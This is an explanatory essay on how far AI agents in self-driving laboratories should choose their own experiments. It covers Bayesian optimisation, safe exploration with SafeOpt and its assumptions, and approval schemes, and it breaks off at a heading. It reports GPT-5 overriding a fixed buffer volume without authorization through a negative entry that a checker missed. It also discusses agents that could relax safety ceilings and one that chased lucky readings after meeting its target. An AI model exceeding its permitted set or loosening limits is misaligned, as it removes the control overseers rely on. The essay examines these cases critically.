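# Should AI systems that design experiments be allowed to choose their own interventions?

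## What does it mean for an AI system to choose an intervention?

*La Agente Óptima* (Möller, Bai and colleagues, 2026) describes an AI agent (a language model that plans and acts through software tools) that controlled a light-driven chemical reaction for five days. The agent chose which conditions to try, and a robot tested them in 23 experiments. The yield (the share of starting material that becomes the wanted product) rose from 30% in the best of the opening runs to 59%. Should people let software make choices like these, and if so, which choices should they keep for themselves?

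AI systems were choosing interventions before language models existed. King (2026), in *The Past and Future of AI Scientists*, reports that an AI system first controlled laboratory equipment directly in 1990, in work by Jan Żytkow and colleagues. King's own robot, Adam, later chose and carried out experiments on yeast genes to decide between rival hypotheses. Chemists and materials scientists now speak of self-driving laboratories, in which software chooses experiments, machines carry them out, and the software uses the results to choose the next ones. Related methods set doses in clinical trials and prices in online shops, where the experiments are on people.

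### Observing and intervening

An intervention is whatever an experimenter deliberately does to a sample, an animal, a person or a market to see the effect. Observation, which leaves the system alone, is a poor substitute for many purposes. Suppose a chemist's old notebooks show that hot runs of a reaction gave more product than cool ones. The chemist may have tended to run the reaction hot on days when the reagent was fresh, in which case heating a stale batch might not yield any more product.

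Galles and Pearl (1995), in *Testing Identifiability of Causal Effects*, explain the difference with a garden sprinkler. Somebody who sees the sprinkler running can infer that the season is dry and that it probably has not rained. Somebody who turns the sprinkler on can infer neither. In their notation the joint probability of the whole scene is a product, with one factor for each variable given its direct causes:

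P(season) × P(rain | season) × P(sprinkler | season) × P(wet | rain, sprinkler) × P(slippery | wet)

When we observe that the sprinkler is on, we keep all five factors and condition on its being on. When we turn it on by hand, we delete P(sprinkler | season), because the season no longer determines whether the sprinkler runs, and set the sprinkler to "on" in the remaining factors. The two calculations can give different answers. *From Dependence to Causation* (2016) points out that the gap between them can be arbitrarily large even for arbitrarily small interventions, and that only assumptions about what causes what can bridge it. *Certifying Interventional Agreement Among Observationally Equivalent Causal Models* (2026) cites a proof by Bareinboim and colleagues that, for almost all causal models, observational data do not determine the effects of interventions. An AI system will therefore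 usually have to apply heat to learn how it affects a reaction.

A wrong prediction does no harm until somebody acts on it, but by the time anyone can tell that an intervention was wrong, the reagent has been used up or the volunteer has swallowed the dose. King similarly writes that when language models are used in laboratories, a false sentence is undesirable, whereas a wrong command can damage equipment, waste scarce material or create a hazard.

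The line between intervening and measuring is a little blurred in practice. In *Embodied AI for Scientific Discovery*, Xu, Wang and colleagues (2026) separate intervention, which changes the specimen or the process, from acquisition, which changes where, when or how an instrument measures it. They add that acquisition can disturb the specimen too, for instance through radiation dose or contact. American research law defines intervention broadly. Under the Code of Federal Regulations (2020), it includes drawing a research subject's blood, even though the purpose is to gather information, and any manipulation of the subject's surroundings for research. The regulations class conversation with the subject separately, as "interaction", although an experimenter who varies a question to see how the answer changes is intervening in the ordinary scientific sense.

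### The experimental loop

A chemist wants more product from a reaction and can vary the temperature, from 20 to 80 °C, and the reagent, one of four on the shelf. A self-driving laboratory would screen these conditions by following the cycle that King describes. It starts from current knowledge, which is the results so far and usually a statistical model fitted to them. The software then chooses an experiment, say reagent B at 55 °C. Many laboratories use Bayesian optimisation for this step, which chooses each experiment from a model that gives both a prediction and its uncertainty.

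The choice then has to be translated into a protocol, a list of volumes, heater settings and waiting times that the machines can follow. This translation can change the experiment without anyone noticing. In the campaign that Möller and colleagues ran, the operator's file gave the lamp a range of 0 to 100%, but the reactor's lamp had only five settings, and the agent restricted the search to those five.

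The intervention happens during execution, and the actual condition may differ from the commanded one. A heater set to 55 °C may reach only 51 °C. Xu and colleagues insist that the record must hold the condition that actually occurred, since otherwise the model would be fitted to a 51 °C result labeled as 55 °C. Measurements can also be ambiguous. The first run of the flow-chemistry campaign returned a yield of exactly zero, which could have meant no product or a missed signal. At the operator's prompting, the agent examined the raw spectrum, found only background where the product's signal should have been, and concluded that the zero was real.

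Finally, the software updates its model, so any earlier mistake affects the next choice. Möller and colleagues saw this in a second campaign, in which the agent sought a mixture of ethanol and detergent whose droplets would meet a surface at an angle of 65°. The selection method worked as intended throughout, but on false data, because the agent's program recorded every failed evaluation as an angle of 180°, about as bad a result as possible. One suggested mixture was scored this way because it contained more ethanol than the equipment could deliver, and the next eight suggestions all stayed below 20% ethanol. Two later failures, which the experimenter traced to a lamp that had shifted slightly, received the same false score at 30 to 36% ethanol, close to the best results up to then.

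### Six decisions inside one verb

Choosing an intervention involves six decisions: which question to ask, what objective to pursue, which interventions are permitted, which of those to run, when to stop, and who or what can change any of these decisions. Only the fourth is called a choice in the loop, but someone or something must settle the others before the loop can start.

The *question* in the reaction screen might be which conditions give the most product, or it might be why reagent D fails in the cold, which calls for different experiments. King finds that present systems rarely decide which scientific problems are important, so people still mostly make this decision.

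The *objective* is the measured quantity that the system tries to raise, lower or learn about. "More product" could mean a higher yield, more grams per hour or more grams per dollar, and the best temperature may differ for each. Canty, Bennett and colleagues note in *Democratization of autonomous chemical and materials research with self-driving labs* that a goal such as "optimize for sustainability" has to be translated into something measurable, perhaps toxicity, waste or carbon footprint, and that each of these measures raises its own questions. Xu and colleagues treat the objective as an input that a person or institution specifies. In the flow-chemistry campaign, however, the operator asked for greener conditions alongside yield, and the agent decided how to measure greenness. It wrote a "green score" made up of penalties for catalyst, reagents and light. Möller and colleagues observe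 that the score resembled ones chemists had earlier designed by hand, and it seems to have done no harm.

The *permitted set* is the range of interventions that people allow the system to choose from. In the screen, it is four reagents at any temperature from 20 to 80 °C. The set includes every combination, so if reagent C decomposes violently above 70 °C, the system is allowed to choose dangerous experiments that the chemist may never have considered. Permitted sets can be much narrower. In *auto-psych* (2026), a system in which AI agents run psychology experiments, the instructions fix the wording, format and order of events, so the agents can choose only the list of stimuli.

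The *pick* is the specific choice, here reagent B at 55 °C. In a self-driving laboratory, the AI system makes this decision by definition, and most of the technical literature is about it. If the permitted set is well chosen, the pick may also be the least troubling of the six decisions.

A *stopping rule* might end the screen after forty runs, or once the yield passes 90%. The rule matters because an agent may keep optimising after further runs have stopped being useful. In *A Physical Testbed for Self-Driving Laboratories*, Qin, Wu and colleagues (2026) gave an agent 48 runs to match each of three target colour spectra by mixing food dyes. The agent matched the targets to within the instrument's accuracy after 10, 23 and 11 runs, but continued each time. It had concluded that the remaining error was measurement noise, so it prepared near-duplicates of its best mixtures to try to get a lucky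 reading. For one target, it also ran simulations to work out how best to get one. This was reasonable, because the objective rewarded the best single reading and nothing told the agent to stop early, and the extra runs used only some coloured water. In an experiment on mice, the same objective and stopping rule would have used more animals without producing any new knowledge.

The sixth decision is the *power to change* the other five. Brunzema, Tiao and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Bayesian Optimization through Surrogate-Augmented Autoresearch*, describe standard Bayesian optimisation as a fixed policy, in which anything that adapts during a run does so by rules that somebody wrote beforehand. Their agent may redraw the search region, revise objectives and constraints, or stop during a run. They tested it on benchmark problems, where a bad revision wastes only computing time. In the reaction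 screen, though, an agent allowed to revise constraints could also remove them. If it attributed poor yields to the chemist's 80 °C ceiling, it could raise the ceiling, so the chemist's limit would not bind it. This is probably the most important of the six decisions, because whoever controls it can change the others.

Actual campaigns divide these decisions in untidy ways, as the five-day reaction shows.

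| Decision | Who made it in the flow-chemistry campaign of Möller and colleagues |
|---|---|
| Question | People, who picked a reaction already published as a test for the robot |
| Objective | The operator asked for yield and greenness; the agent defined greenness |
| Permitted set | The operator supplied the chemistry and the limits; the agent turned them into seven variables and adjusted the lamp settings |
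| Pick | The agent chose six opening runs; Bayesian optimisation chose the other 17 |
| Stopping rule | The campaign ended after 23 runs; a monitoring program would have halted it after five apparent failures in a row |
| Power to change | The operator dropped greenness partway through; the agent rebuilt the campaign around yield and kept the earlier data |

King grades autonomy from 0 to 5, and at level 3 the system runs the loop while people specify the objective, the available actions and the boundaries. The campaign roughly fits that level, but a single grade cannot show that the agent wrote part of its own objective.

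### Approving an experiment and approving a campaign

People can control the system's choices in two main ways. Under per-experiment approval, a person approves each experiment before it runs. The other way is campaign approval, where a person approves one objective, permitted set and budget for a whole series of experiments, called a campaign, and the system then chooses within those limits.

*Closing the Analyze-to-Design Gap* (Liu, Isbrandt and colleagues, 2026) describes a laboratory system at the University of Toronto built around campaign approval. A researcher approves the objective, the metric, the instrument method, the injection volume, the budget and the list of samples, then separately switches the agent on, and can stop it at any time. In the trial, the agent worked for 8 hours and 27 minutes without a message from the researcher, submitting 13 samples and analysing 16 results.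 Per-experiment approval would have required waking someone or leaving the instrument idle. The stakes were low because people had already designed and prepared the reactions, and the agent decided only the order of measurement and which samples to repeat.

A chemist who approves each run of the reaction screen sees "reagent C, 78 °C" and can object, whereas one who approves the whole campaign once has to think of that combination in advance, along with every other one in the set, including the many that the software will never try. Campaign approval saves time by moving the hard thinking to the beginning, so its value depends on how well the chemist does that thinking. The droplet campaign used an arrangement between the two, in which the agent worked in small batches and the operator approved each one.

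Campaign approval also depends on the limits staying fixed. About twenty minutes after approving the Toronto campaign, the researcher decided to have every sample measured and raised the limit from 20 injections to 30. The software had no way to amend an approved campaign, so the change went directly into the campaign record, outside the approval step. It harmed nobody, and the decision was the researcher's to make. But Liu and colleagues rightly count this as a limitation of their design, because if a limit can be changed outside the approval step, there is little assurance about who will change it next.

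Research on people has institutions for the same purpose. An ethics board, called an institutional review board (IRB) in the United States, must approve such research before it begins. Saint Mary-of-the-Woods College, for example, defines that approval as permission to conduct research "within the constraints set forth by the IRB", much like campaign approval. In clinical trials, a data monitoring committee of independent experts sees the results as they accumulate and can advise stopping or changing the trial. But a company that runs an A/B test, an online experiment that shows randomly chosen users different versions of a product, price or message, may well make all six decisions on its own.

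### Who bears the risk, and can anyone undo the harm?

A dye-mixing robot and a drug trial can run the same loop under the same form of approval, but they are not equally safe. Such cases differ in who or what bears the risk, whether the harm can be undone, and how quickly anyone would notice it.

Qin and colleagues chose food colouring because little could go wrong with it. The risks in the reaction screen are to glassware and anyone standing near it, whereas the risks in a drug trial are to patients, who did not design the experiment and may not benefit from it.

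Laboratories can buy more reagent, but some equipment is very hard to replace. *Benchmarking Autonomy in Scientific Experiments* (2026) proposes an autonomy scale for large shared research facilities and rejects full autonomy there as an "unacceptable operational risk", partly because a failure would cost so much. It accepts full autonomy as an aspiration for chemistry laboratories that own and operate their equipment.

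*Autonomous labs are running science experiments 24/7* (Sisson, 2026) describes how a jammed rack or spilled sample at the A-Lab, a self-driving materials laboratory in Berkeley, halts the work and alerts a graduate student. By contrast, when the lamp shifted in the droplet campaign, the agent received only a missing number.

The three features need not go together. If reagent C causes a runaway reaction at 80 °C, everyone in the building will notice immediately but be unable to undo it. A heater that runs four degrees cool hurts nobody and is easy to fix, yet it may go unnoticed until another laboratory fails to repeat the result. Delayed side effects of a drug are worse than either, because they can be permanent and may appear only after the software has assigned the same dose to the next group of patients.

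## How does an algorithm pick the next experiment, and can it stay safe while exploring?

In most self-driving laboratories, the software uses a formula to score each permitted experiment, runs the one with the highest score, and recalculates the scores when the result arrives. Some formulas favor experiments likely to be informative, and others favor those likely to produce a good result. Neither kind accounts for danger unless someone designs it to.

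### Scoring experiments by what they teach

Suppose the chemist wants to know why reagent D fails in the cold, and thinks two explanations are equally likely: it does not dissolve, or it dissolves but reacts too slowly. Warming the mixture to 55 °C would probably give more product in either case, so the result would not help to decide between them. The chemist could instead keep the mixture cold and wait four times as long. The chance of seeing more product might then be, say, 90% if the reaction is merely slow and 10% if the reagent never dissolves. The long cold run will probably make less product than the warm one, but it is the better experiment for this question.

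In 1956 the statistician Lindley proposed a general way to score experiments whose purpose is to gain knowledge about the world and not to reach a decision. It uses entropy, a measure of uncertainty that equals zero when the answer is known and 1 bit when two answers are equally likely. The *expected information gain* of an experiment is the uncertainty now, minus the uncertainty that will remain, on average, once the result is in. Rainforth, Foster and colleagues (2023), in *Modern Bayesian Experimental Design*, write the experiment as ξ, its outcome as y and the unknown quantity as θ, which gives

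EIG(ξ) = H[p(θ)] − E<sub>y</sub>{ H[p(θ | y, ξ)] }

Here H is the entropy, p(θ) describes the experimenter's beliefs beforehand, p(θ | y, ξ) describes them after seeing y, and E<sub>y</sub> averages over the outcomes that the model predicts. For reagent D, the uncertainty starts at 1 bit. Whichever way the long cold run turns out, one explanation will end up with a probability of 90% and the other with 10%, which leaves an entropy of 0.47 bits. The expected gain is therefore 0.53 bits, compared with zero for the warm run.

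In active learning, the software repeats this calculation after every result, so each choice of experiment depends on the earlier results. King reports that Eve, the robot that followed Adam, used active learning to choose which compounds to screen in early-stage drug discovery. The calculation can be slow because the software has to simulate many possible outcomes for each candidate experiment and compute how each outcome would change its estimates. Rainforth and colleagues describe several recent ways to speed it up.

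They also warn that the method depends on how well the model matches the real process. If reagent D fails because moisture condenses in the cold flask and destroys it, both of the chemist's explanations are wrong, but the software would still finish the long cold run 90% confident in one of them.

The formula also has no term for cost or harm. Rainforth and colleagues note that the same framework can maximise other measures of value, so a laboratory could subtract a penalty for risk. Somebody would then have to decide how many bits of information to subtract for a harm such as a broken vessel.

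### Scoring experiments by what they might achieve

A chemist who only wants more product will probably use Bayesian optimisation, which is very common. *A Decade of Bayesian Optimization for Controller Tuning and Robot Learning* (Stenger, Brunzema and colleagues, 2026) reports that one Google service that relies on the method has tuned the parameters of more than 70 million problems.

The statistical model is usually a Gaussian process. Stenger and colleagues reviewed 110 papers in which Bayesian optimisation tuned physical hardware, and only one used a different kind of model. For any condition the chemist might try, a Gaussian process gives a bell curve of possible results, with a mean μ (the prediction) and a standard deviation σ (the uncertainty). It assumes that similar conditions give similar results, so σ is small close to conditions the laboratory has already tested and grows with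 distance from them.

Consider a new reaction, which the chemist can run in a sealed vessel at 60, 80 or 100 °C. Most of the runs so far were near 60 °C and none was near 100 °C. The model predicts yields of 50 ± 2, 58 ± 4 and 60 ± 10 percent, where the number after ± is one standard deviation. A popular way to choose between them is the upper-confidence rule, which scores each condition x as the mean plus beta times the standard deviation:

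score(x) = μ(x) + β σ(x)

The number β sets how much the uncertainty counts. With β = 2 the scores are 54, 66 and 80, so the software picks 100 °C.

In this case 100 °C also has the highest predicted yield, by two points, but the software would choose it even if the prediction were much lower. If the model predicted a yield of only 47% at 100 °C, eleven points lower than at 80 °C, the score would be 67, which is still the highest. The rule ranks conditions by the highest yield they could plausibly give, and that figure rises when the laboratory knows less about a condition.

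If the run at 100 °C yields 75%, the chemist has a much better reaction. If it yields 45%, the chemist has lost only one run. The uncertainty at that temperature might then shrink to ± 2, which would bring the score down to 49, and the software would probably choose 80 °C next. A rule that used only the predicted yield could keep choosing a mediocre temperature and never test a hotter one that was better.

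Active learning would also choose 100 °C, but it ignores the predicted yield and picks the run that provides the most information about the yield curve. Under a Gaussian process, one run provides ½ log₂(1 + σ²/s²) bits, where σ is the standard deviation of the model's prediction at that temperature and s is the standard deviation of the measurement error. If s is 2 percentage points, the three temperatures offer about 0.5, 1.2 and 2.4 bits.

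Stenger and colleagues recommend more complex rules that do not require anyone to set β by hand, such as max-value entropy search, which favours the experiment expected to reveal the most about the best achievable result. Another rule, Thompson sampling, is used in some clinical trials and picks the option that looks best under a random draw from the model. All these rules give some advantage to conditions whose results are uncertain.

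Favoring experiments with uncertain yields is a good policy when the worst outcome is a wasted run. But a laboratory that doesn't know the yield at 100 °C usually doesn't know the hazards either, because nobody has tried that temperature. A rule that favors uncertain yields will therefore tend to pick experiments with unknown dangers.

### Adding a pressure limit

Now suppose the pressure in the vessel must stay below 5 bar. The software fits a second model to the pressure readings and predicts 3.0 ± 0.2, 3.8 ± 0.4 and 4.5 ± 1.0 bar at the three temperatures. All three predictions are below the limit, but a safety check should use the pessimistic end of each range, so the software again adds two standard deviations and rejects any condition whose upper bound exceeds 5 bar.

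| | 60 °C | 80 °C | 100 °C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Predicted yield (%) | 50 ± 2 | 58 ± 4 | 60 ± 10 |
| Yield score | 54 | 66 | 80 |
| Predicted pressure (bar) | 3.0 ± 0.2 | 3.8 ± 0.4 | 4.5 ± 1.0 |
| Upper bound on pressure (bar) | 3.4 | 4.6 | 6.5 |
| Outcome | allowed, lower score | run | refused |

If the model is right, a run at 100 °C has about a 31% chance of exceeding 5 bar, compared with about 0.1% at 80 °C. The pressure at 100 °C is therefore too uncertain to allow the run, even though uncertainty about the yield made that temperature attractive.

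The software may later allow the experiment at 100 °C, because the runs at 80 °C show how fast the pressure rises as the vessel gets hotter. If the gauge reads 3.8 bar a few times at 80 °C, as predicted, the prediction for 100 °C might narrow to 4.5 ± 0.2 bar. Its upper bound would then be 4.9 bar, and the software could run the experiment. If the gauge reads 4.2 bar instead, the prediction might move to 5.2 ± 0.2 bar, and the software would still refuse. The safe region, meaning the part of the permitted set that the software currently treats as safe, can grow in this way without anyone running an experiment that looks dangerous at the time.

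None of this is necessary when the chemist already knows which conditions are dangerous. If reagent C decomposes above 70 °C, the chemist can remove those conditions from the permitted set. Stenger and colleagues call known constraints straightforward because the software can check them before the experiment. A limit is harder to enforce when it applies to something the laboratory can learn only by experimenting.

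Software that handles "constraints" may still violate them while it searches. *On Safety in Safe Bayesian Optimization* (Fiedler, Menn and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes constrained optimisation, which looks for a final answer within the limits but allows violations along the way, from safe optimisation, which tries to avoid violations throughout. Constrained optimisation is fine for a simulation but would be the wrong choice for a pressure vessel.

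Some methods allow for a few failed experiments. A common shortcut is to give every failed run the same bad score, as the agent's program did in the droplet campaign. Stenger and colleagues explain that an arbitrary penalty next to good results can distort a Gaussian process model around them, because the model assumes a smooth response. Choosing a penalty that avoids this may take considerable expertise.

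### What SafeOpt guarantees

The best-known method for safe exploration is SafeOpt. Sui, Gotovos and colleagues introduced it in *Safe Exploration for Optimization with Gaussian Processes* (2015) for problems such as choosing electrical stimulation for patients with spinal injuries. The original version keeps the objective itself above a threshold. Later versions allow separate limits on other measured quantities, such as the pressure in the example vessel. *Regret Bounds for Safe Gaussian Process Bandit Optimization* (2020) compares these versions with the original.

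1. People supply at least one condition that they know to be safe, say 60 °C.
2. After each run, the software calculates an upper bound on the pressure at every condition in the safe region.
3. It extends the region to nearby conditions, using a known limit on how steeply the pressure can rise. If the upper bound at 80 °C is 4.6 bar and the pressure can rise by at most 0.05 bar per degree, everything up to 88 °C is safe.
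4. Within the region it marks the conditions that might turn out to be the best ("maximisers") and those whose results might enlarge the region ("expanders").
5. It runs whichever of these is most uncertain.

In symbols, a new condition x′ joins the region if u(x) + L·d(x, x′) ≤ 5 for some x already in it, where u is the upper bound, L is the steepest possible slope and d is the distance between the two conditions.

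SafeOpt includes expanders because a cautious optimiser can get stuck. Sui and colleagues compared it with a simpler rule that applied the upper-confidence score within the safe region. The simpler rule sometimes skipped unpromising conditions at the edge of the region, so it did not find that the region extended further and missed better results beyond it. SafeOpt does test such conditions. In *Collaborative Safe Bayesian Optimization* (2026), which applies a later version to mobile networks, this can mean exploring a part of the network where coverage may be poorer. So "safe" exploration can still give some people worse service for a while, as long as it stays above the threshold.

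Sui and colleagues guarantee that, with probability at least 1 − δ, where people choose δ, every experiment in the campaign stays within the limit. With the same probability, the algorithm also finds a condition almost as good as the best one it can safely reach, within a bounded number of runs.

The guarantee covers all the experiments together, which is important because small risks add up over many runs. Suppose a campaign had forty runs, each exactly at the two-standard-deviation edge, with a 2.3% chance of exceeding the limit. If the errors were independent, the chance of at least one violation would be about 60%. The theorem therefore requires a wider margin than a fixed β of 2 provides, and that margin depends on how many runs there have been and how complicated the response could be.

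If the best conditions lie beyond a band of dangerous ones, SafeOpt will never reach them, and Sui and colleagues show that no algorithm with the same information could certify them as safe. SafeOpt also has to check conditions one by one on a grid. The flow-chemistry campaign of Möller and colleagues had seven variables, so a grid with ten levels of each would contain ten million conditions. Fiedler and colleagues offer a variant that avoids the grid for problems of moderate size.

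Sui and colleagues tested SafeOpt on simulated functions, film ratings, and data from 351 electrical stimulations of rats with spinal cord injuries. With the rat data, the ordinary upper-confidence rule soon chose settings below the safety threshold, while SafeOpt explored a large share of the reachable settings. With the film ratings, SafeOpt very rarely made an unsafe recommendation. This is encouraging, although recommending a film that somebody dislikes does little harm.

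### The missing number

The theorem is sound, but the software people run often does not meet its conditions. Sui and colleagues' formula for the safety margin multiplies one of its terms by 300, which can make the margin so large that the algorithm does not explore at all. As far as Fiedler and colleagues could find, every implementation had replaced the formula with something more convenient, typically a constant β of 2, 3 or 4.

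They ran SafeOpt 10,000 times on a simulated function with β = 2, each time from a random safe start, and 2,862 runs broke the safety limit at least once. With a valid modern formula for β, none did. The pressure example above also used β = 2, so its search was cautious but had no safety guarantee. Stenger and colleagues report that a constant of 2 or 3 is still usual in practice, and think it can still produce usefully cautious behaviour. That seems fair, as long as the safety case does not rely on the theorem.

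A valid formula is also hard to use because it requires an upper bound on the norm of the response curve, a number that, roughly speaking, is larger when the curve is bigger or more jagged. Fiedler, Menn and Trimpe (2025), in *Safety in safe Bayesian optimization and its ramifications for control*, argue that engineers currently have no reliable way to derive such a bound from what they know about a system, and that methods that depend on it cannot be assured safe in practice. In the 2024 experiments, setting the norm to 2.5 instead of 10 led to violations in 1,338 of 10,000 runs, when the chosen δ of 1% should have allowed about 100. If the guess is too high, the margins may become so wide that the algorithm never leaves its starting point.

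Fiedler and colleagues' method, LoSBO, takes the statistical model out of the safety check and uses only the steepest possible slope and the largest possible measurement error. Suppose the gauge reads 3.8 bar at 80 °C and is accurate to 0.1 bar, and the pressure cannot rise by more than 0.05 bar per degree. At 100 °C it can then be at most 3.8 + 0.1 + 20 × 0.05 = 4.9 bar, so the software may run an experiment there. If those two bounds and the starting point are right, no run will break the limit, and this guarantee is not probabilistic. The Gaussian process still helps to choose among the safe conditions, so a bad model can waste runs but not make them unsafe. This looks like the most useful of the recent changes, mainly because a chemist can judge whether a bound on the slope is reasonable, which nobody can do for a bound on a norm.

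Tokmak, Krishnan and colleagues (2025), in *Safe exploration in reproducing kernel Hilbert spaces*, instead estimate the norm from the data. Their program generates many random curves that fit the results so far, calculates the norm of each, and takes a value near the top of the range. They used the resulting algorithm on a real inverted pendulum, a pole that a motor has to keep balanced, and proved that the algorithm is safe with high probability. The proof assumes that the norm of the true curve behaves like the norm of one more of the random curves. It is hard to see how a chemist would check that assumption for a reaction that nobody has yet run at high temperature.

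Other successors change different parts of the method. *Safe Bayesian optimization across noise models via scenario programming* (2025) extends it to more kinds of measurement error, and *Safe learning-based control via function-based uncertainty quantification* (2026) builds the bounds on the response differently. *Safe Bayesian Optimization with Counterfactual Policies* (2026) adjusts the margin after each experiment, based on whether that experiment broke the limit. This could work well for film recommendations, where the system can learn from a few violations, but with a pressure vessel the first violation may be the accident the margin was meant to prevent.

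### When the assumptions fail

A better formula for the margin still relies on the assumptions that the starting point is safe, the response is smooth, and somebody is measuring the hazard.

The starting point usually comes from experience, which may be wrong or out of date. The chemist's notes might record a safe run at 80 °C when the heater reached only 76 °C. In *Agentic AI for Self-Driving Laboratories in Soft Matter*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026) point out that instruments drift and reagents vary from one lot to the next, so a condition that was safe last month may not be safe today. SafeOpt assumes that the response to a given set of conditions doesn't change over time. Stenger and colleagues describe versions of Bayesian optimisation that discount or delete old data when conditions change, but if the deleted data established a safe starting point, someone has to establish it again.

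Assuming a *smooth response* is reasonable for many reactions, but the assumption can fail abruptly. Suppose a reagent decomposes at 90 °C and the pressure rises by 20 bar within one degree. The correct value for the steepest slope would be 20 bar per degree. With a pressure of at most 3.9 bar at 80 °C, the algorithm could then raise the temperature by only about 0.06 of a degree at a time, which makes exploration almost useless. If the chemist instead entered 0.05 bar per degree because it fits every run so far, the algorithm would certify 100 °C as safe and run the experiment at that temperature. Fiedler and colleagues point out that estimating the slope from more data doesn't solve the problem, because collecting those data already requires safe experiments.

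The assumption also needs a measure of how close two experiments are. A temperature of 82 °C is close to 80 °C, but reagent B is not obviously close to reagent C, and a safe run with one may be poor evidence about the other. The theorem also does not account for wear, because Sui and colleagues consider only problems in which one choice does not alter the conditions for the next. If ten hot runs weaken a seal, the eleventh is more dangerous than the tenth even at the same temperature, and the model cannot represent the difference.

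The assumption that somebody *measures the hazard* is the most worrying, because it can fail without leaving a trace in the data. The software protects the vessel against high pressure because the chemist fitted a gauge and set a limit of 5 bar. Suppose the reaction also releases a toxic gas above 75 °C, which nobody anticipated. With no sensor, model or limit for the gas, the software runs the experiment at 80 °C as planned. The theorem still holds because it covers only pressure. If the gas escapes through a leaking seal, the gauge reads lower, which might even make hot runs look safer than the model had predicted.

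More experiments will not correct this kind of mistake, because they can make the pressure model very accurate without providing any information about the gas. Someone might discover the gas only by breathing it. A smaller δ does not help either, because δ is the allowed chance of breaking the listed limits, not the chance that the list is incomplete.

SafeOpt's first medical example shows how easily a safety test can measure something other than the hazard. Sui and colleagues describe the aim as finding useful stimulation while avoiding painful stimulation. But the rat data were recordings of muscle activity, and a setting counted as safe if the response was strong enough. That may be a decent proxy, since bad settings are often both ineffective and painful, but a setting that produced a strong response and a lot of pain would have passed the test.

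The mathematics also assumes that the safety measurement from one experiment arrives before the algorithm chooses the next one. Delayed side effects break this assumption, which is a problem for dose-finding trials.

### Choosing by reasoning in text

An AI agent that reasons in text might have foreseen the gas. Given the recipe and asked what could go wrong, it could recall the side reaction from the chemical literature, or find it in the supplier's safety sheet, and recommend a sensor before the first run. It does not need the response to be smooth, because it can read that a reagent decomposes at 90 °C and expect an abrupt change there. It can also reason about whether reagents B and C are chemically alike. An agent can also catch mistakes in the operator's file, as the one in the flow-chemistry campaign did on a small scale when it corrected the lamp range.

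The agent has no equivalent of δ. When it writes that a run at 100 °C is safe, no theorem links that statement to how often such runs go wrong, and it may well answer differently if someone rewords the question. A laboratory can usefully test the agent on known hazards and count how many it misses, but the count is evidence about similar cases and does not put an upper limit on the risk of a new reaction.

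Chen and colleagues warn that, without grounding and verification, a language model's suggestions are prone to subtle violations of feasibility or safety constraints. These violations can be easy to miss because a fluent explanation can make a bad choice look as if somebody had checked it.

SafeOpt fails when its list of hazards is incomplete or its assumptions are false, but both are written down before the campaign begins, so a chemist can check them line by line. An agent may account for hazards that are not on any list, but nobody can check beforehand all the hazards it will account for or miss.

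It therefore makes sense for the agent to add to the list and for an algorithm to enforce it. Chen and colleagues favour a similar division, in which a language model proposes actions and separate tools check them. In the example, the agent would suggest the gas sensor, the chemist would set a limit on the gas, and the safe optimiser would apply both limits to every run.

This works only if the agent can add limits but not relax them. An unnecessary limit reduces the chemist's yield somewhat, but changing the steepest-slope setting from 20 bar per degree to 0.05 would void the safety guarantee. Neither value would look dangerous to someone reading the settings file.

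## What do self-driving laboratories decide for themselves today?

In the best-documented systems of 2025 and 2026, software chooses the experiments and does much of the interpretation, while people set the goal and control the materials. A few systems also choose scientific questions or write the rules for telling a real result from a false one. The systems worked with bacterial extract, yeast, DNA and food dye, so they are evidence of what laboratories delegate when a mistake has minor consequences.

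Two older systems are Adam, a yeast robot that King's group reported in 2009, and Coscientist, which Boiko, MacKnight and colleagues reported in 2023 in *Autonomous chemical research with large language models*. Coscientist used a language model for planning and connected it to laboratory equipment.

### GPT-5 and the cost of a protein

Soon after releasing the language model GPT-5 in August 2025, OpenAI connected it to a robotic laboratory in Boston belonging to the biotechnology company Ginkgo Bioworks. The task was to find a cheaper recipe for cell-free protein synthesis, which makes proteins without living cells. The laboratory breaks open bacteria, extracts their protein-making machinery, and mixes it with DNA, salts, sugars and other chemicals. OpenAI's *GPT‑5 lowers the cost of cell-free protein synthesis* (2026) explains that these ingredients interact, which makes the best combination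 hard to find by intuition.

In *Using a GPT-5-driven autonomous lab to optimize the cost and titer*, by Smith, Wong and colleagues, people set the objective, which was the lowest cost per gram of a green fluorescent protein. They also fixed 9 of the 20 microlitres in each reaction: 5 of bacterial extract, 2 of DNA and 2 of a standard buffer. GPT-5 chose how to fill the remaining 11 from a list of reagents that people had stocked. It designed whole plates at a time, each with 78 different mixtures in four copies, and Ginkgo's staff wrote the programs that moved the robots.

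A checking program rejected designs that the robots could not execute, such as those that called for an out-of-stock reagent. Since some designs failed, the team generated twice as many as it needed, then chose among the valid ones. In the first three rounds, a second language model acting as a senior scientist scored them. The team used no scores in the next two rounds, and in the last round it graded GPT-5's reasoning against criteria that human experts had written. The senior-scientist scores do not seem to have helped much. The best recipes came from high-scoring and low-scoring designs alike, and costs kept falling in the rounds without scores.

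The six rounds took six months and tested 29,527 mixtures on 480 plates. OpenAI attributes more than 36,000 mixtures and 580 plates to these rounds, but Smith and colleagues give those figures for the whole project, which presumably included plates outside the rounds.

The best mixture made the protein for $422 a gram, 40% less than the $698 the team calculated from figures that Olsen and colleagues had recently published, and it produced 27% more protein per litre. The team did not run Olsen's recipe alongside its own. It is hard to say how much of the improvement came from GPT-5's choices, because the largest jump came in the fourth round, just after people had changed the DNA, improved the extract, and given GPT-5 internet access, data-analysis tools and Olsen's paper.

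GPT-5 did contribute at least one good idea before it saw that paper, which was to replace nucleoside triphosphates, an expensive group of DNA and RNA building blocks, with cheaper monophosphates. R&D World reports that the same swap was central to Olsen's savings.

During the campaign, GPT-5 could suggest reagents outside its permitted set, but only people could add them. It repeatedly suggested such reagents in its laboratory notebook. The team asked it to rank them, bought the ones that suppliers sold, and added those to the permitted set. Several ended up in the best mixtures. Most of the enzymes it suggested were not for sale, so they were never tested.

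On one plate, however, GPT-5 overrode the fixed 2 microlitres of buffer on its own to make room for more reagents, and the checking program accepted the design. Scientific American's *AI-designed experiments run by robots hint at a new approach to biology* appears to describe the same plate. GPT-5 had entered a negative volume of water, which Ginkgo's technicians noticed, but they ran the plate anyway with a slightly larger total volume. The team then added a check for this error. A second plate contained only glucose and ribose because GPT-5 had converted units incorrectly.

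Two bad plates out of 480 is a low rate, and these wasted only reagents. But the first error is more worrying, because nobody had authorized GPT-5 to change the buffer. It could do so only because the checking program did not test for a negative number.

People could easily have stopped the campaign, because they decided how many plates to run in each round and had to load the reagents for the robots.

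### Eve and the choice of question

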